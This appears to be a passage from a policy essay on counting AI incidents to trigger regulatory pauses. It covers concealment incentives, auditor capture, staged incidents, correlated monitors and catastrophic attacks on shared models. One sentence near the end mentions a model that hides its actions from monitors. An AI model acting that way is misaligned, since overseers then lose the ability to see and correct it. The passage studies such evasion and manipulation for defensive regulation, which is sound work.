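The agency that keeps the count may also want it to be low. After a strike in 1981, the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers, and the FAA then cited falling reports of near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. Moore (1987) writes in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that were missing from the database. The FAA later raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589, which changed the increase between the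 two years from 5% to 24%. Carelessness may explain the gap, since some reports never reached headquarters and inspectors never investigated others. From 1985 the FAA logged every report on arrival. An AI regulator should do the same and let outsiders check anonymised copies.

Reporting a disease outbreak can have consequences similar to a pause, because other countries may restrict trade and travel. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries. From 1988, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported outbreaks risked closer checks on their citizens. The share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about 5 percentage points a year, relative to the earlier trend. After 1996, when countries that documented an epidemic could get subsidised vaccine, the share rose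 by about 6 percentage points a year.

The evidence that rewards increase reporting is stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a control, the rise in reporting remained clear but the fall became only weakly significant. They also warn that a study like theirs can't prove causation. The fall was largest among countries with few previous cases, which could more plausibly claim to have none. Small AI companies would be in a similar position. A regulator could reward their reports with free expert testing, or with details of attacks that other companies have seen.

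### Immunity for people who report

In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing 92 people. United had already warned its own pilots about the danger, but there was no system for telling other airlines. The FAA responded with a reporting programme, but according to General Aviation News (2012), nobody submitted a report, because the FAA could take away pilots' licences.

The NASA system that replaced it offers limited immunity. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot who filed a report broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

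Aviation reporting in Denmark fell after reports lost legal protection and rose after protection returned. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose its reports' contents. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). A new law in 2001 made reporting compulsory, banned the authority from disclosing reports, and protected people from prosecution based on what they had reported. Flight reports then rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

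Some of that increase was probably a recovery. If reports halve and then grow by 75%, they reach only 87.5% of their original level. Denmark also introduced the duty and the protections together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A case from the Netherlands suggests that fear of punishment discourages reporting. Moxon reports that the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed a 50% drop in reporting on the prosecution of three controllers, even though the court didn't punish them.

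Several proposals would bring this approach to AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that reporting under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act could follow European aviation law, which makes reporting compulsory, protects fair treatment for the people who report and removes identifying details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that can give companies lower penalties or immunity if they find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. A safe harbour could also help with a problem that Trout and colleagues describe in cyber insurance, where companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

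Immunity works less well for an aggregate trigger. A pilot who reports a mistake doesn't ground the airline, but an AI company with complete immunity from fines would still lose money if its reports contributed to a pause. Protection is therefore more useful for employees, who may have less to lose from a pause than their employer. American airlines and other operators already run 767 reporting programmes for pilots, mechanics, dispatchers and other staff, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. An AI version would need to let engineers report directly to the regulator without asking their employer.

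### Audits and penalties for concealment

Outside auditors can find incidents that a company hides, but the company may win them over. Chinese cities used to run their own air quality stations, and officials sometimes sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving their assigned firm other work. The chance that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

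After such a contract, the stations reported cleaner air but satellite readings didn't change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities collusion undid 65% to 130% of any improvement from the reform. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, which fits the idea that officials wanted better figures to help their careers. For AI, this means a regulator should choose and pay the auditors and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. The ban might discourage qualified firms from applying.

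An auditor who reads random conversations will probably miss rare incidents. If 2 users in a million suffer an incident each month, a sample of 100,000 users will usually contain none. A better method is to start with incidents confirmed outside the company and check how many the company reported. Suppose courts, banks and hospitals confirm 50 incidents involving one company's assistant, and the company reported 30 of them. Its reporting rate is probably around 60%, unless incidents confirmed this way are unusually easy for the company to notice.

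Concealment is also less worthwhile when the information can come from outside sources. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* makes this argument about the World Health Organization, which can learn of outbreaks from sources other than governments. The same rules tell countries to use no more restriction than they need, so a country loses less by reporting an outbreak honestly. Companies would likewise lose less by reporting harm honestly if an AI pause were narrow rather than broad.

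Fines for hiding incidents have to be large to make up for a low chance of getting caught. If hiding incidents lets a company avoid a pause that would cost it €50 million, and auditors catch one case in ten, the fine must exceed €500 million. The EU caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover. Under a similar cap, a company with €10 billion in turnover would risk at most €300 million. Its expected fine would be €30 million, so it would save money by hiding incidents. If auditors caught one case in five, the expected fine would rise to €60 million, which is more than the pause would cost. A fine for hiding incidents doesn't affect a company that never looked for them, so the law also needs to require companies to look.

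### Ten companies under one limit

Suppose ten equal companies make the fifty assistants, and each company's assistants cause 20 of the 200 monthly incidents. If one company halves its incidents, the total falls by only 5%, to 190. That is still above the threshold of 150, so the regulator pauses every company's releases. At the earlier costs of €20 million for a repair and €50 million for a pause, the company that made the repair loses €70 million, while its rivals lose €50 million each.

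Five companies would have to make the repair to bring the total down to 150. If four had already made it, the fifth would gladly spend €20 million to avoid the pause. But the first four would have had to trust that others would follow, and the five companies that did nothing would avoid the pause without spending anything. Ten companies might agree on a plan if antitrust law allowed it, but fifty probably wouldn't.

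Exempting companies with low harm rates restores each company's incentive to reduce harm. Suppose each company has 10 million users and 2 incidents per million users a month, and the regulator exempts companies with a rate of 1 or less. A company can then avoid a pause that would cost it €50 million by spending €20 million to halve its incidents, even if no rival improves.

The exemption should depend on a year of data, because a small company can qualify by luck in a single month. A company with 1 million users and a true rate of two incidents per million users per month will have one or none in about 41% of months. Over a year it would average 24 incidents, and the chance of 12 or fewer is about 0.5%.

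A charge for each incident also rewards improvement, and it works before a pause is near. At €200,000 per incident, a company that prevents 10 incidents a month saves €24 million a year, more than the cost of the repair. The regulator could instead collect a fixed €500 million a year and divide the bill by each company's share of incidents:

- Before the repair, each company pays 20/200 of the bill, or €50 million.
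- After one company halves its incidents, it pays 10/190, or about €26 million.
- Each of the other nine then pays 20/190, or about €53 million.

The first company still saves about €24 million. But if all ten halve their incidents, each pays €50 million again, so a charge per incident is fairer when the whole industry improves.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models firms whose security breaches can spread to one another. It proves that each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the damage to others, and that the shortfall is largest at firms whose breaches would spread furthest. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, propose a legal minimum for prevention, and charges that rise as more institutions come to rely on the same AI model.

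To apply exemptions or charges, a regulator needs incident counts and usage figures for every company, and a rule for assigning blame. Finke notes that it may be unclear whether an incident is the fault of an AI system or of its user, owner or manufacturer. If a scammer writes messages with one company's assistant and clones a voice with another's, the regulator has to decide whether to count half an incident or a whole one against each company. Both remedies should also come with audits, because they give companies more reason to hide incidents. A company with a low reported rate escapes the pause or pays less.

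### Rushing releases before a pause

Companies that expect a freeze have a reason to release products early, like traders who sell before a trading halt. If the monthly total is 140 incidents and each of the ten companies rushes out a release that adds 2 more, the total reaches 160 and the rush causes the freeze.

The regulator could remove most of the advantage by making the freeze cover anything released in the previous 30 days. To protect companies whose plans were genuine, it could exempt releases that had been registered months earlier and had passed their safety tests. For this, it would need to keep a register of release dates and stop companies from registering dozens of dates just in case.

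Keeping the running total secret would make it harder for companies to rush out products before a freeze, but the public couldn't check whether officials were ignoring a breach. If the rules tightened in stages, for example with extra testing from 120 incidents a month, companies would gain less from releasing products just before a freeze. When a freeze ends, companies may release everything they have been holding back on the same day, so the regulator could limit how many users get each new product in its first weeks.

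### Staged incidents

Some people would want a pause. A company with an exemption could gain customers while its rivals couldn't release anything. A foreign government might want to slow another country's AI industry, and campaigners who think AI should stop anyway might exaggerate reports. If there were already 140 incidents in a month, 11 more would be enough to pass the limit.

Staged incidents wouldn't stand out, because deliberate misuse is already common. Finke cites a repository that attributed 211 of 370 AI incidents in 2025 (57%) to malicious actors. Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for ending restrictions, whether or not doing so serves the purpose of those conditions. The regulator therefore has to guard against manipulation meant to trigger restrictions and manipulation meant to end them.

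Investigators can remove invented cases by confirming that a victim exists and checking the company's logs. This takes time, and it doesn't remove real harm that somebody caused to raise the count. Such cases still reveal weaknesses in the systems, and criminals can probably use any weakness that a hostile state can. The regulator could group incidents that come from the same people and respond to those people before it restricts an entire industry.

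Using several indicators makes manipulation harder. For example, the regulator could use the earlier indicator, with its baseline of 20 and limit of 30, alongside others that are just as good and vary independently.

| Rule for a pause | False alarms in normal months | Chance of catching a doubling in its first month | Indicators to inflate to cause a pause | Indicators to suppress to prevent one |
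| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator passes its limit | 2.2% | 96% | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two pass | 0.05% | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three pass | 0.14% | 99.5% | 2 | 2 |

Requiring both of two indicators protects against staged incidents, but it lets a company avoid a pause by suppressing only one. Requiring any two of three indicators is a better rule.

The figures in the table depend on the indicators being independent. Nagaraj and Lee show how much shared errors matter. If N monitors each have error variance σ², and r is the correlation between their errors, the variance of their average is

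σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

If the errors of any two monitors have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. In one example, a fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because falsifying that log corrupts all five results. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so one fake story could enter both. Bank losses, hospital records and account bans come from different organisations and would be much harder to fake together. In China, satellite readings exposed the problem because the cities couldn't influence them.

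### Attackers who move to uncounted harms

Better monitoring can also push attackers towards harms that nobody counts. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's results, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a detectable method and an undetectable one. If both offer the same returns, the attacker splits the effort evenly. Under one plausible assumption about how quickly returns diminish, halving the returns from the detectable method raises the undetectable method's share of effort from 50% to 80%.

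The result depends on the attacker's total effort staying fixed. Some criminals would give up when their usual method stopped working, and total harm would fall. But a regulator that sees fewer incidents on hosted assistants should check whether the criminals have moved to open-weight models before it takes credit for the drop.

### Catastrophes without earlier incidents

Even an honest and complete count of incidents can't provide warning of a catastrophe if no smaller incidents come before it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that attacks on shared systems, such as an AI model that hundreds of banks use, are likely to happen this way. In their model, attackers who want money go after ordinary targets, because attacking a system that everyone depends on is expensive and invites retaliation. The shared system is instead attacked by those who want to cause damage.

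Their theorem concerns the average loss in the worst outcomes, a standard measure of financial risk called expected shortfall. If a damaging attack has probability p and causes loss M, then

average loss in the worst share s of outcomes = M, whenever s ≤ p

For example, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs €10 billion, and losses in all other years are below €100 million. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is €10 billion, and it would stay the same if ordinary fraud halved. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that incident history, which comes mostly from attackers who want money, is a biased guide to the worst risks. A regulator cannot learn from a long list of frauds how likely it is that someone with no interest in money will attack for the first time.

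The theorem assumes that the two types of attacker are fixed and that every ordinary loss is smaller than the catastrophic one. The wider model assumes that attackers are rational and know the defences in advance. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how many attackers of the second type exist or what they can do.

The theorem doesn't fully prove the claim about history. If the chance of an attack really were 1% every year, a long enough record would reveal it, though 50 years would pass without an attack about 60% of the time. Another result in the same work gives a better reason to distrust the record, which is that attackers can change targets as reliance on a shared system grows.

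Suppose an attack on a shared AI model costs the attacker €60 million, including the risk of punishment, and gains €1 million for each firm that uses the model. An attack on a single firm makes a profit of €1 million. With 50 firms using the model, attacking it would lose €10 million, so attackers choose single firms and the record contains no attack on the model. Once 62 firms use it, attacking the model makes a profit of €2 million, so attackers switch to it. No one could have predicted this switch from the earlier incidents.

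A fast response may not help either. Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible event that happens instantly. This follows almost directly from their assumptions that the event takes no time and that intervening during operation doesn't change its likelihood. Many real attacks take hours or days, leaving some time to react. For faster attacks, the only protection is to remove the dangerous ability or access beforehand.

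A supporter of aggregate triggers can reply that other rules cover these cases. Capability tests can stop a dangerous model before anyone gets hurt, and a single-event trigger, like the one for 10 deaths in the AI Kill Switch Act, doesn't depend on a running total. This is a good reason to have all three kinds of rule, but even together they leave gaps.

Capability tests cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, usually in one model at a time. In the shared-model example, the danger grew because more firms used the model, even though the model itself stayed the same. A regulator would also have to track how many banks, hospitals and utilities depend on each model. Nagaraj and Lee recommend supervising the providers of such models as critical suppliers. They also recommend stress tests that assume a successful attack on the shared system and estimate the resulting damage. These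 tests don't require any incident history.

A single-event trigger based on deaths or losses can prevent a second catastrophe but not the first. If the event is the release of a dangerous virus, stopping the AI system won't contain the virus. The trigger could respond to near misses instead, such as a model that hides its actions from monitors. But the developer is often the only one who sees a near miss, and has the same reason not to report it as a company whose reports count towards a total.
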